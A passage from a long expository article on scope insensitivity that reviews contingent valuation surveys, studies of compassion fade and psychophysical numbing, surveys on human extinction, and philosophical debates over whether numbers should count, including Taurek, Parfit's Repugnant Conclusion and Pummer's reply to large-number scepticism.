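Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, adds that a few very large offers distorted the averages. Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, is one of the method's main defenders. He reanalysed the data with the most extreme answers trimmed and found that offers rose by about $8.50 for each additional 1% of the bird population saved, although the averages still did not rise at every step. He concedes that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick shopping-mall survey should count the study as evidence of insensitivity to scope.

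Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. They reported no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed their data too, and the table shows his results without the two largest offers.

| Birds saved a year | Desvousges and colleagues, mean | Schkade and Payne, mean | Schkade and Payne, mean without two largest offers | Schkade and Payne, median |
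|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $54 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $62 | $30 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $88 | $50 |

Without those two people, the average rises at each step, and the elasticity is about 0.11. With fewer than thirty people per group, that figure is imprecise. Still, the slower interviews seem to have produced some response to the number of birds, though far less than a proportional one.

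### Explanations for flat offers

Yudkowsky explains the result with the picture of a single exhausted bird, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman argued that people judge a group by a typical member, or prototype, so the number of birds should hardly affect how much they offer to pay. The number should matter more when the same person prices different numbers of birds, because the comparison draws attention to it.

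When a survey asks people how much they would pay for several amounts of the same good, they almost always offer more for larger amounts, Carson reports. Critics of the method reply that these respondents are only trying to look consistent, and Arrow and colleagues rejected the design for a similar reason. A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that consistency isn't respondents' only concern. They valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more. They valued a third rise much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

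Kahneman had earlier proposed that respondents' dollar figures express an attitude, like marks on a rating scale, and show how strongly they approve of protecting nature. If so, the figures should depend on people's opinions and not on what the programme would achieve. His evidence was that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in the lakes of one small district, Muskoka. Carson points out that Kahneman published no statistical test of this claim, and that in his own graph the figure for the whole province is about 50 per cent higher.

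Environmentalists usually offer more than other people, but this does little to settle the matter, because anyone who values wildlife more should be willing to pay more for it. Carson's best counter-evidence is that answers across surveys range from 65 cents for a fishing plan in Florida to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the anglers and patients were pricing something for their own use, and Kahneman first made his claim about things that people value without using them.

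Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch later argued that respondents were buying moral satisfaction. They borrowed James Andreoni's term "warm glow", meaning the pleasure people get from the act of giving. If respondents are paying for a warm glow, they should offer a fixed sum for any programme that seems worth supporting. There should also be many offers of nothing alongside some large ones, as with charities, because most people ignore most appeals and give a fair amount to the few they choose. Critics have observed this pattern in open-ended surveys. Carson objects that, in Andreoni's model, people get no warm glow from paying taxes anonymously, which is how many of these surveys propose to collect the money.

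If the explanation is right, people may offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 without misjudging the size of the problem. They are paying for a feeling, and saving 2,000 birds may provide it just as well. The panel thought the feeling could be real and still not be something a polluter should pay for. Many economists reply that the motive does not matter as long as the person would actually pay.

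A more ordinary explanation is that respondents doubt large programmes will work. If they think a programme three times as large is only a third as likely to work, its expected benefit is the same, and it makes sense to offer the same amount. On this explanation, offers should level off or fall for the most ambitious programmes, but rise with size again once researchers adjust for how likely each respondent thinks success is. In one of the surveys Carson reviews, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because nobody believed in the complete plan. Doubt alone can't easily explain the bird results, because someone who valued every bird equally would have to think the largest programme about ninety times less likely to work than the smallest.

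The last explanation, diminishing marginal value, involves no error or doubt. Each additional bird may be worth less than the one before, in which case offers should rise by smaller and smaller amounts. In the Atlanta survey, the first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each. The other 198,000 added $8, or about 0.004 cents each, so the value of a bird would have to fall roughly a thousandfold after the first 2,000. The panel found such an abrupt drop hard to reconcile with consistent choices. A concern only for the survival of the species does not explain the offers either, because the deaths did not endanger any species and people with that concern should have offered nothing.

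Several of these causes probably operate at once. A prototype or a warm glow could explain why people offer a substantial sum for a small programme, and disbelief could limit how much more they offer for a large one. A flat average therefore doesn't show how any one respondent chose a price.

### How often surveys fail

Carson argues mainly that insensitivity is avoidable. He lists more than 30 comparisons between separate groups in which respondents offered significantly more for the larger or better programme. By his count, 19 concern goods with substantial passive-use value, such as old forests and wetlands. He attributes the few failures to small samples, vague descriptions, doubts about whether the programme would work, and telephone or shopping-mall interviews in which people give the questions little attention. A pilot survey on toxic chemicals in fish found no difference between a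 complete and a partial information programme, but a later survey with a clearer questionnaire did.

Some of the results on the list depended on the choice of statistical test. Another group of researchers working for Exxon had asked people how much they would pay to protect three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They used a test that ignored the order of the sizes and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.42). Carson and a colleague regressed the same data on acreage and found a significant slope (*p* = 0.01). The same survey also compared areas that differed much more in size. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas, which gives an elasticity of about 0.44.

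A later and larger count looks much worse for the method. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods that people value wholly or partly without using them. After weighting studies that shared data and splitting mixed results, they found 54 per cent failed the scope test. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent in 1987–2001 to 59 per cent in 2001–2016. If poor design were the main cause, the rate should have fallen as researchers learned from earlier mistakes.

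These counts conflict less than they seem to. Carson was trying to refute the claim that insensitivity is inevitable, and thirty successes are enough to do that even if there are as many failures. His list also includes goods that people use themselves, such as hunting trips and medical care, which Burrows and colleagues left out. A failed test is also weak evidence that people ignore size, because a small survey can easily miss a real difference.

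Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, show how much the measured effect of a problem's size on willingness to pay can depend on the analysis. They asked people how much they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. At first, the only statistically significant difference was between a very large spill and a small one. People were willing to pay 1,869 kroner to avoid the very large spill, 72 per cent more than the 1,086 kroner they would pay to avoid the small one. The effect of size became clearer when the researchers allowed for each person's belief that the plan would work, excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions, took account of sample sizes and assumed diminishing marginal utility.

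Adjusting for belief directly supports the disbelief explanation. Assuming diminishing utility provides weaker evidence, because it builds the expected shape into the model before fitting it. Researchers who can choose among several adjustments also have several chances to find a significant result. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg conclude only that failing a scope test is not enough to make a survey invalid.

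Changing the form of the question may help more than adjusting the answers. Boyle describes a move towards choice experiments, in which respondents see several levels of damage side by side and choose between them. In one study that used both a choice experiment and an older type of survey, responses to the choice experiment were more sensitive to scope. But according to Boyle, choice experiments may exaggerate what people would really pay by more than the older surveys do.

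### Passing the test and responding in proportion

A scope test shows only whether the elasticity is above zero, so with enough respondents, even a tiny elasticity will pass. Schkade and Payne's data pass in Carson's reanalysis, although the line he fitted implies that a typical offer only doubles when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. The table shows how the payment changes at different elasticities.

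| Scope elasticity | Payment for 10 times as much | Payment for 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

Burrows and colleagues could calculate elasticities for 21 studies. Twelve were below 0.2, including nine below 0.10, and only three were above 0.5. In more than half of the studies, people would pay at most about 2.5 times as much for a problem 100 times larger, if the elasticity held over that range. Burrows and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that warm glow is an important part of people's answers. Diminishing value or disbelief could also produce low figures, so the elasticities alone are weak evidence for any one cause.

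Some critics of contingent valuation propose that courts require survey answers to pass an adding-up test. If people would pay $30 to clean one lake, and a further $20 to clean a second once the first is clean, they should offer $50 for both together. Carson answers that economic theory predicts people will pay more for a large programme than for a small one, but not how much more, and that stricter tests rest on strong assumptions about people's preferences.

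In *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead (2016) also considers the adding-up test a flawed measure of whether a response is large enough to matter, and proposes scope elasticity instead. He simulated the elasticities that two simple forms of preference would produce, and found that the estimates he gathered from actual surveys fell within the simulated range. This is a useful check on whether answers could come from ordinary preferences, but it can't establish which elasticity is correct, because the width of the range depends on the preferences he assumed.

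None of these economists requires an elasticity of 1. But when elasticity is low, the price people put on a small problem cannot be scaled up in proportion to estimate the price of a larger one. An agency that scaled up the $80 offered for 2,000 birds in this way would arrive at $8,000 per person for 200,000 birds, whereas the people in Atlanta who were asked about 200,000 birds offered $88.

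## Concern for people as the number at risk grows

A respondent in the Atlanta survey could think that one more duck matters little when millions of ducks survive. Few people would openly say the same about a human being, and many religious and humanitarian traditions give every human life equal weight. Psychologists have therefore looked for insensitivity to numbers when the victims are refugees, starving children or people in the path of a flood.

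### Three possible curves

Three curves could describe how concern changes with the number of people at risk. In psychophysical numbing, total concern keeps rising, but each further life at risk adds less than the one before. In compassion fade, total concern or help falls as the number of people in need rises, and in the strictest version the fall starts with the second victim. An inverted U combines the two, so that concern rises while the group is small and falls once it is large. Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that people value a single life highly when it is the only one at risk, but that it loses that value when it is one of many.

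| Curve | Total concern from one victim to a few | Total concern from hundreds to many thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Psychophysical numbing | Rises | Rises a little |
| Compassion fade | Falls | Falls or stays low |
| Inverted U | Rises | Falls |

An experiment needs at least three group sizes to tell these curves apart, and it has to measure total concern. Concern per victim can't distinguish them because it falls under numbing, under fade, and beyond the peak of an inverted U. The common finding that people spend less per victim on larger groups therefore fits all three.

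Numbing has an exact form, which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, borrow from research on the senses. Perceived brightness and loudness tend to follow a power function, and concern for *n* lives may do the same:

concern = *k* × *n*^β

The exponent β is the scope elasticity of concern. In an earlier study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars, β was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large (the paper gives "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5). With the same exponent, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would seem about 18 times as valuable as cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000, although each saves 1,000 people.

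When participants in the war study saw the same totals as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, meaning their responses were almost proportional to the number of deaths. If number perception alone caused the numbing, changing the units should not have removed nearly all of it.

### A fixed rescue in a larger crisis

In 1994, more than a million Rwandans fled into Zaire. That summer, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 undergraduates to compare aid programmes as if they were officials in a small developing country. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to refugees with cholera. One would save 41 per cent of the people in a camp of 11,000, and the other under 2 per cent of those in a camp of 250,000.

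The students compared each of these two programmes separately with a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive scores favoured the refugees. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one −0.20. When the researchers asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44 per cent of the students chose the small camp, 14 per cent the large one, and 42 per cent had no preference.

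There could be good reasons to prefer the small camp, since a little water might start a riot in the large one, and people there might soon catch the disease again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, several of them as a reason to help the *large* camp.

A second experiment tested these reasons. The researchers asked 162 students in Oregon whether to send a plane whose equipment could keep 1,500 disease victims alive each day. The students would have sent it to a small camp 93 per cent of the time and to a large one 59 per cent. If they feared riots or infection, their preference for small camps should have been strongest where clean water was scarcest. It was equally strong whether the camp already had 5 per cent or 93 per cent of the water it needed.

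Only 60 per cent of the students understood that the plane would save about the same number of people in either camp. The researchers dropped the 17 per cent who thought it would save more in the small camp, since that belief gave them a good reason to prefer it. They kept the 23 per cent who thought it would save more in the large camp, whose mistake should have weakened the result.

The students also reacted little to probability. They rated the benefit of a plane that was certain to work at 5.67 out of 8, and that of a plane with a 60 per cent chance of working at 5.33, although the expected number of lives saved was 40 per cent lower.

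In the third experiment, 165 students played the head of a medical charity and named the smallest number of lives a treatment must save to receive $10 million in funding. Sixty-five per cent required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same answer for every disease, with a median of 100.

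The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. This time 60 per cent ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and 16 per cent by the proportion. Most of them apparently accepted that the number matters more, but did not apply that principle when they saw one disease at a time.

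These experiments do not show which of the three curves is right, because the students rated a rescue of fixed size, not their concern for each camp as a whole. The results also don't prove that a compressed sense of number is the cause. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, suggest that bad feelings about the people left out reduce the pleasure of helping. They asked 543 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the warm glow they would feel if they gave money to help one child. The average was 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 beside another child they could not help, and 47.1 beside six such children. The same effect could explain the students' ratings, since a rescue of fixed size leaves out far more people in a camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000.

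Olivola proposes a different cause in an article for the British Academy. Events that kill a few people are much more common than events that kill thousands, and people judge a death toll by comparing it with others. They therefore become sensitive to differences between small tolls and insensitive to differences between large ones. Ordinary experience of the news would be enough to produce this pattern, without an inherited scale of concern. If Olivola is right, sensitivity should vary between countries with different histories of disaster.

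### One child, two children, eight children

Charities often show donors a single named child. People tend to give more to one identified person than to a group of unidentified or "statistical" victims, which is called the identifiable victim effect. That comparison changes both the number of victims and whether they have names and faces. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) kept the names and photographs and changed only the number of children. The table shows students' average donations in Swedish kronor. In the experiments with real money, each student could give up to 70 kronor.

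| Participants | Money | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 students | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| 168 students | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| 107 students | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 131 students, unrelated children | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Same experiment, children as a family | Hypothetical | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Total donations fell from the second child onwards, as compassion fade predicts but psychophysical numbing does not. Two children received 30 per cent less than one in the first hypothetical test, but only 12 per cent less in the real-money version of that test. The 12 per cent fall is also statistically fragile, because it reaches the usual threshold only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a fall. None of the donation experiments went beyond eight children, so they provide no direct evidence about responses to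 thousands.

The researchers also attached sensors to the faces of the 107 students. The cheek muscle used for smiling was most active when the students saw one child and much less active when they saw two. The more active it was for a single child, the more the student tended to give. A muscle associated with negative feelings showed no significant trend. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that donors lose a pleasant feeling as the group grows, perhaps the warm glow that Kahneman and Knetsch suspected of influencing survey answers about the environment.

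Putting the same children in one photograph and calling them a family brought donations back up, but donations still were not proportional to the number of children. A family of eight received almost exactly as much as one child, which came to about 4 kronor per family member.

The last experiment concerned deaths rather than donations. In it, 559 students in Oregon chose between two plans for responding to a hypothetical derailment of a train carrying poisonous chemicals. One plan gave an even chance of 60 or 40 deaths, an expected loss of 50. The other gave an even chance of 150 deaths or none, an expected loss of 75. About half chose the riskier plan, and many said they were drawn to the possibility that nobody would die.

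For another group, the good outcome of the riskier plan was the death of one named engineer, John Davis, instead of no deaths. This raised the expected number of deaths only from 75 to 75.5, but the share choosing the plan dropped to 34 per cent. With two named engineers it was 33 per cent and with three it was 40 per cent, although the last rise could be due to chance. Attention to one man moved people *towards* the plan with fewer expected deaths, so an emotional response to an individual does not always make a decision worse by the standard of expected value.

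### How general the fall is

Paul Slovic co-wrote the papers on the refugee camps and the children, so results from other teams are especially valuable. The broadest evidence is *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. It found that people intended to help less, and gave less help, when there were more victims, so the effect is not limited to Swedish students. The pooled estimate may still be too large if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

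In the same meta-analysis, group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, the feeling directed at the victims themselves. This counts against the stronger claim that people feel less sympathy for many than for one. But when the group was larger, people expected to feel less good about helping and thought they would make less difference. A donor can care as much about eight children as about one and still give less, because the gift seems less satisfying or less useful.

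Cameron and Payne offered an alternative explanation, that donors who face a large group expect to be overwhelmed and protect themselves by turning their attention away. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that Cameron and Payne found the fall in concern only among people skilled at regulating their emotions. Västfjäll and colleagues found that negative feelings tended to grow with the number of children but did not predict donations. If Cameron and Payne are right, a weak response to a large disaster may come from a strong first reaction that the person then suppressed.

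The evidence for the identifiable victim effect has also weakened. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate it in 2023 and failed, which removes a reason to assume that a single face will reliably attract more help than a statistic. Their result does not directly refute compassion fade, because an experiment can compare one named child with eight named children whether or not names make people more generous.

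Outside the laboratory, concern may even grow with the number of victims. In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that online crowdfunding projects raised more when the group of victims seemed larger. This was not a randomized experiment, so projects for larger groups might also have had better publicity. But the donors were spending their own money on causes they had chosen, and the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that concern peaks at one person.

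Big natural disasters also attract large donations. Donors gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute this partly to vivid coverage with many personal stories, and they put the economic damage at more than $250 billion. Donations can therefore rise with the size of a disaster and still cover only a small part of the loss, as psychophysical numbing would predict.

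### Brain responses to lives at risk

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, tested all three curves on the same people. They scanned the brains of 25 British residents aged 20 to 37 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In the scanner, each participant read 200 short "headlines" adapted from real events. Each headline gave a country, a threat to life and the number of people at risk, from one to tens of thousands. Half were about the United Kingdom and half about 56 other countries. Two seconds after each headline, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared.

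Another 100 trials involved money. Participants began with a million credits, which served as entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes, and each trial put some of the credits at risk. These trials tested whether the brain would respond to large numbers when money was at stake.

Brain activity rose with the logarithm of the number of credits in visual areas and in part of the prefrontal cortex. No region became more active as the number of British lives at risk increased, and activity fell in many, including areas people use to think about others' minds. For lives abroad, activity in many regions was low for one person, higher for 2 to 500 people, and low again for more than 500.

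The money results make it less likely that participants had simply stopped reading large numbers. For lives, though, the response to British headlines fell as the number at risk grew, while the response to foreign ones rose and then fell, mainly because one foreigner at risk produced much less response than one Briton.

The inverted U is the weaker finding. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler tested for it after looking at plots of the same data, although earlier research had suggested the shape. Their test compared the average for the three middle group sizes with the average for the smallest and largest. The middle average can be higher even if only one end is low, so a significant result does not by itself establish both a rise and a fall.

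Lower activity also doesn't necessarily mean less concern. The researchers suggest that people can imagine the perspective of one victim but not of ten thousand. A participant may have pictured less when the number was large and still thought the event was worse. Two other results support this caution. After the scan, participants rated headlines about larger numbers of people as more emotionally negative. In three regions linked to emotional responses to other people's pain, the difference between "DEAD" and "ALIVE" also grew with the number of victims. The fall in activity appeared earlier, while the lives were at risk and participants didn't yet know the outcome.

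The participants also took a survey in which they played a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of twelve projects to prevent flood deaths. The table shows average spending on four of the British projects, with totals calculated from the spending per person.

| Lives saved | Average spending per person | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
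| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

Spending per person fell by a factor of nearly 1,900, but total spending rose almost sixfold. The stated amounts therefore fit psychophysical numbing, while the same people's brain responses to British lives look like compassion fade. Across the whole range, the scope elasticity is about 0.19, close to the 0.22 in Carson and Mitchell's survey on drinking water.

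The £100,000 cap makes these figures hard to interpret. For the largest project, nobody could spend more than £9.25 per person, so the average of £7.04 was about three-quarters of the maximum. Matching the £13,175 spent on one life would have taken £142 million. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that spending per person was already falling in small groups, where only two or three of the 25 participants spent the full amount. They are right, and spending £13,175 on each of five lives would have taken about £66,000, well within the cap.

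However, those two or three people had a large effect on the averages. If two participants gave £100,000 to save one life, they accounted for £8,000 of the £13,175 average, and the cap prevented them from offering more for five lives or thirty-two. A larger survey without a cap could show how much of the decline the cap caused. The researchers recommend such a test, in which the choices have real consequences.

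The sample limits how far the results apply. The available funding determined its size, which is too small to show how individuals differ. Most participants were young and left-leaning, and all 23 who reported a vote in the Brexit referendum had chosen "remain". The team collected the data in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. If Olivola is right that people learn their sensitivity from the death tolls they come across, Britons might respond differently after seeing pandemic deaths reported in the thousands.

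### Judgements about human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered the extreme case, a disaster that kills everyone. He asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills all of it. He expected most people to see a larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only extinction would end human history.

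Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 2,302 people in Britain, in the United States and at the University of Oxford. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. If they ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, they were asked whether the gap between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. Someone who chooses the gap between 80 and 100 per cent judges extinction to be uniquely bad.

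Only 23 per cent of the British participants did so without a prompt. The share was 50 per cent in a second version, where the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. It was 77 per cent in a third, where survivors would eventually build a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers also questioned a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction, their most important cause.

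| Group | No prompt | Reminder of the long-term future | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British participants | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American participants | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths, and counts them correctly, should say that the first 6.4 billion make the greater difference, so the answer most participants give without a prompt is not scope insensitivity. These participants seem to leave out everyone who might live later, whose moral weight philosophers dispute.

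Schubert and colleagues found further signs that immediate deaths dominate people's judgement. Among British participants, 44 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and 47 per cent did so when the catastrophe left people alive but unable to have children. The zebra result also appeared in the American sample, but the increase for sterilisation was smaller there and not statistically significant.

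The reminder may have corrected an oversight or suggested the answer the researchers wanted. The description of a very good future also changed what humanity stood to lose. Both show that a few sentences of background can greatly change how people answer survey questions about extinction.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also shows that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In one American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

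People ranked preventing human extinction low even though they thought extinction was a real possibility. The median American estimate was a 5 per cent chance within a century, which would mean an expected 400 million deaths among eight billion people. The median estimate in a Chinese sample was 15 per cent. But Americans said the risk would have to reach about 30 per cent, and Chinese participants 40 per cent, before preventing extinction deserved to be the top priority.

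This gap could reflect scope insensitivity, doubt that governments can find effective measures, or a belief that present suffering should come first. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but those participants did not give extinction significantly higher priority over other issues than the rest did.

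## Whether moral judgement should scale with numbers

To argue that people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys set too high a threshold for making extinction the top priority, one has to assume a moral view about how much the number of deaths should matter. Surveys can't show which view is right, and philosophers disagree about it.

### When a flat response is reasonable

A limited personal budget can justify giving the same amount to large and small disasters, since most moral views allow people to give their own needs some priority. But a tight budget justifies only how much people give, not how they divide it. A donor who splits $50 evenly between a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 and one that saves a life for every $500,000 could give it all to the first at no extra cost.

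Diminishing value and doubt, two of the proposed explanations for flat survey answers, can also justify a flat response in some cases. Each additional duck may matter less than the one before. Anyone who thinks human lives count equally can't say the same of them, because the last victim of a flood loses as much as the first. Doubt about whether a programme will work justifies a flat response only if the chance of success falls as fast as the number of people it would save rises. A programme that would save 100 times as many people but is half as likely to succeed is still worth 50 times as much.

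None of these reasons applies to a health ministry that must choose between two programmes, each of which would use all of its $10 million. One would save 100 people and the other 10,000. The money is not the officials' own, every life counts equally, and both programmes are certain to work. If the officials see little difference between them and choose the one that saves 100, they let 9,900 more people die.

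### Taurek's challenge

Some philosophers reject even that conclusion. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that a group's larger size is not in itself a reason to help it rather than a smaller group. He imagines owning a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people think he ought to save the five.

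Taurek thinks that if he knew and liked David, he could give him the drug instead of saving the five without doing wrong, and he suspects that many readers agree. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that he had a duty to save the five, liking David should not cancel that duty. An army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers could not escape it by preferring to treat a friend. Taurek infers that there was never a duty to save the five.

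Taurek also asks what anyone could say to David if the drug were David's own. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he might reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as he would, and nobody would lose five. If all six are strangers, Taurek suggests tossing a coin to give everyone the same chance. Sanders points out that the same reasoning calls for a coin toss between saving one person and saving ten billion.

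In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that people may give priority to themselves and those they love, but that this permission depends on what they would lose. David may keep his drug because he would die without it. A stranger who loses nothing either way has no such excuse for letting the five die.

Parfit also defends adding up losses against Taurek, who writes that he can't understand a sum of different people's pains, since nobody feels the total. Parfit replies that one person can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse than a single migraine, without ever feeling the fifty together. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering, in the same sense of the word. He also denies that counting people shows unequal concern for them, because more people count for more only because "each counts for one."

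Parfit sees some value in giving David a chance but thinks the five lives outweigh it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a compromise: it may be right to toss a coin when choosing between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, but not between groups of very different sizes.

There is another answer to David's question in public decisions, where officials often set a rule before anyone knows whom it will help. Suppose the six know only that one of them will need the whole dose. Each has a five-in-six chance of survival if the rule is to save the five, but only a one-in-two chance if the rule is to toss a coin. The coin toss is therefore worse for everyone, as far as each of them can tell. This reasoning fails when people know their group in advance, as patients with a rare disease do, and Parfit's argument must then justify saving the five without this support.

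### The Repugnant Conclusion

Deciding how much numbers should count is harder when the losses are unequal. Parfit thinks someone could consistently save one person from agony rather than any number of people from a minor pain, and still save a million people rather than one when the harms are equal. His book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case of a conflict between the number of people and their quality of life.

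Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each scoring 100 on a scale where a life barely worth living scores 1. Their total welfare is one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives score 1 have twice as much. If the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare, the second population is better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. By this standard, however large and happy a population is, some much larger population of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

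The problem remains even if we reject total welfare as the measure. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö reaches that conclusion by steps that each look like an improvement. The first step raises the ten billion people at 100 to 101 and adds 990 billion people at 1 who are glad to be alive. Everyone who already existed has gained. The second step brings everybody to 3. The original people lose 98 each, or 980 billion in all, and the others gain 2 each, or 1,980 billion. The worse off gain more than the better off lose, but the result is a trillion people at 3.

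Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion. He argues that each theory designed to avoid it has consequences that are even harder to believe, and that the opposition to it rests on a bare intuition, which several distorting influences may have shaped. One suspected influence is the size of the numbers. A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that it comes from an unreliable source, and Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, sets out the one about numbers before replying to it. In general form it runs:

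1. People cannot relevantly imagine very large numbers.
2. To have a reliable intuition about a case that turns on a very large number, a person must relevantly imagine it.
3. Therefore nobody has reliable intuitions about such cases.

In this argument, an intuition is a claim that simply seems true, and imagining a number means grasping it well enough to weigh it against something else. The argument doesn't apply to claims that follow from a principle. For example, we can know that seven billion mild pains are worse than 100,000 without picturing seven billion of anything, because more pain is worse. This principle alone doesn't support the Repugnant Conclusion, because the larger population has worse lives.

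Pummer finds such distrust as early as McTaggart in 1927. He quotes John Broome's remark about tens of billions of people in *Weighing Lives* (2004): "these numbers are beyond intuition". Broome compares the problem to building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye, but people who wanted to span broad rivers with steel and concrete needed engineering theory.

Research on number perception gives the argument some support. A person who pictures each population as an enormous crowd would miss the 200-fold difference in size and notice only the difference in quality of life, which would bias them against the Repugnant Conclusion. Discrediting their intuition would remove an objection to the conclusion, but it would not prove the conclusion true. The argument also applies to any feeling that a future containing trillions of people must matter overwhelmingly, because that feeling is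 also an intuition about a large number.

### Intuitions that start from small numbers

Pummer grants that people can't imagine very large numbers. His main example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with one minute of mild hangnail pain for each of many other people. Many people feel that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. A sceptic replies that these people are picturing hundreds of years of hangnail pain when they should be picturing billions of years.

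So Pummer starts with amounts that people can imagine. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, and most people can imagine a year of continual mild pain. Two years of torture seem worse than 4 years of mild pain, and worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years. If some larger amount of mild pain would outweigh the torture, he argues, people should become less sure of their verdict as the amount grows. Many don't, so they have reason to think they would still judge the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnails. He says most of this also applies to the Repugnant Conclusion, where the test could start by comparing ten excellent lives with 40, 80 and 160 barely worthwhile ones.

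Opponents can extrapolate in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on at the same ratio. Pummer answers that many people become less confident in these comparisons once the torture lasts minutes or hours.

That second series also shows a weakness in Pummer's own. If one second of torture were as bad as 10,000 hangnails, two years of torture would equal about 630 billion hangnails, or 1.2 million years of hangnail pain. Going from 4 years to 128 covers about a hundredth of one per cent of the way there, so confidence that the torture is worse could stay steady even if the hangnails did become worse at 1.2 million years. Pummer suggests that football fans can imagine a stadium of tens of thousands of people with a year of pain each, but that still covers only a few per cent. His reply works best for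 someone who thinks the two kinds of harm differ so much that no exchange rate exists, which is the point in dispute.

Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also rejects the debunking argument, including versions based on scope insensitivity and the limits of number perception. The survey evidence does seem a weak basis for the argument. Warm glow or disbelief can lead people who understand the numbers to offer the same amount regardless of scale, so such offers don't show a failure of imagination.

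Pummer claims only that people who have these intuitions may rely on them, which leaves open how many people have them. Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin studied people's judgements about populations in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Such experiments can establish how common an intuition is and whether it persists when the question is reworded, but not that it is true.

### One chance in a million

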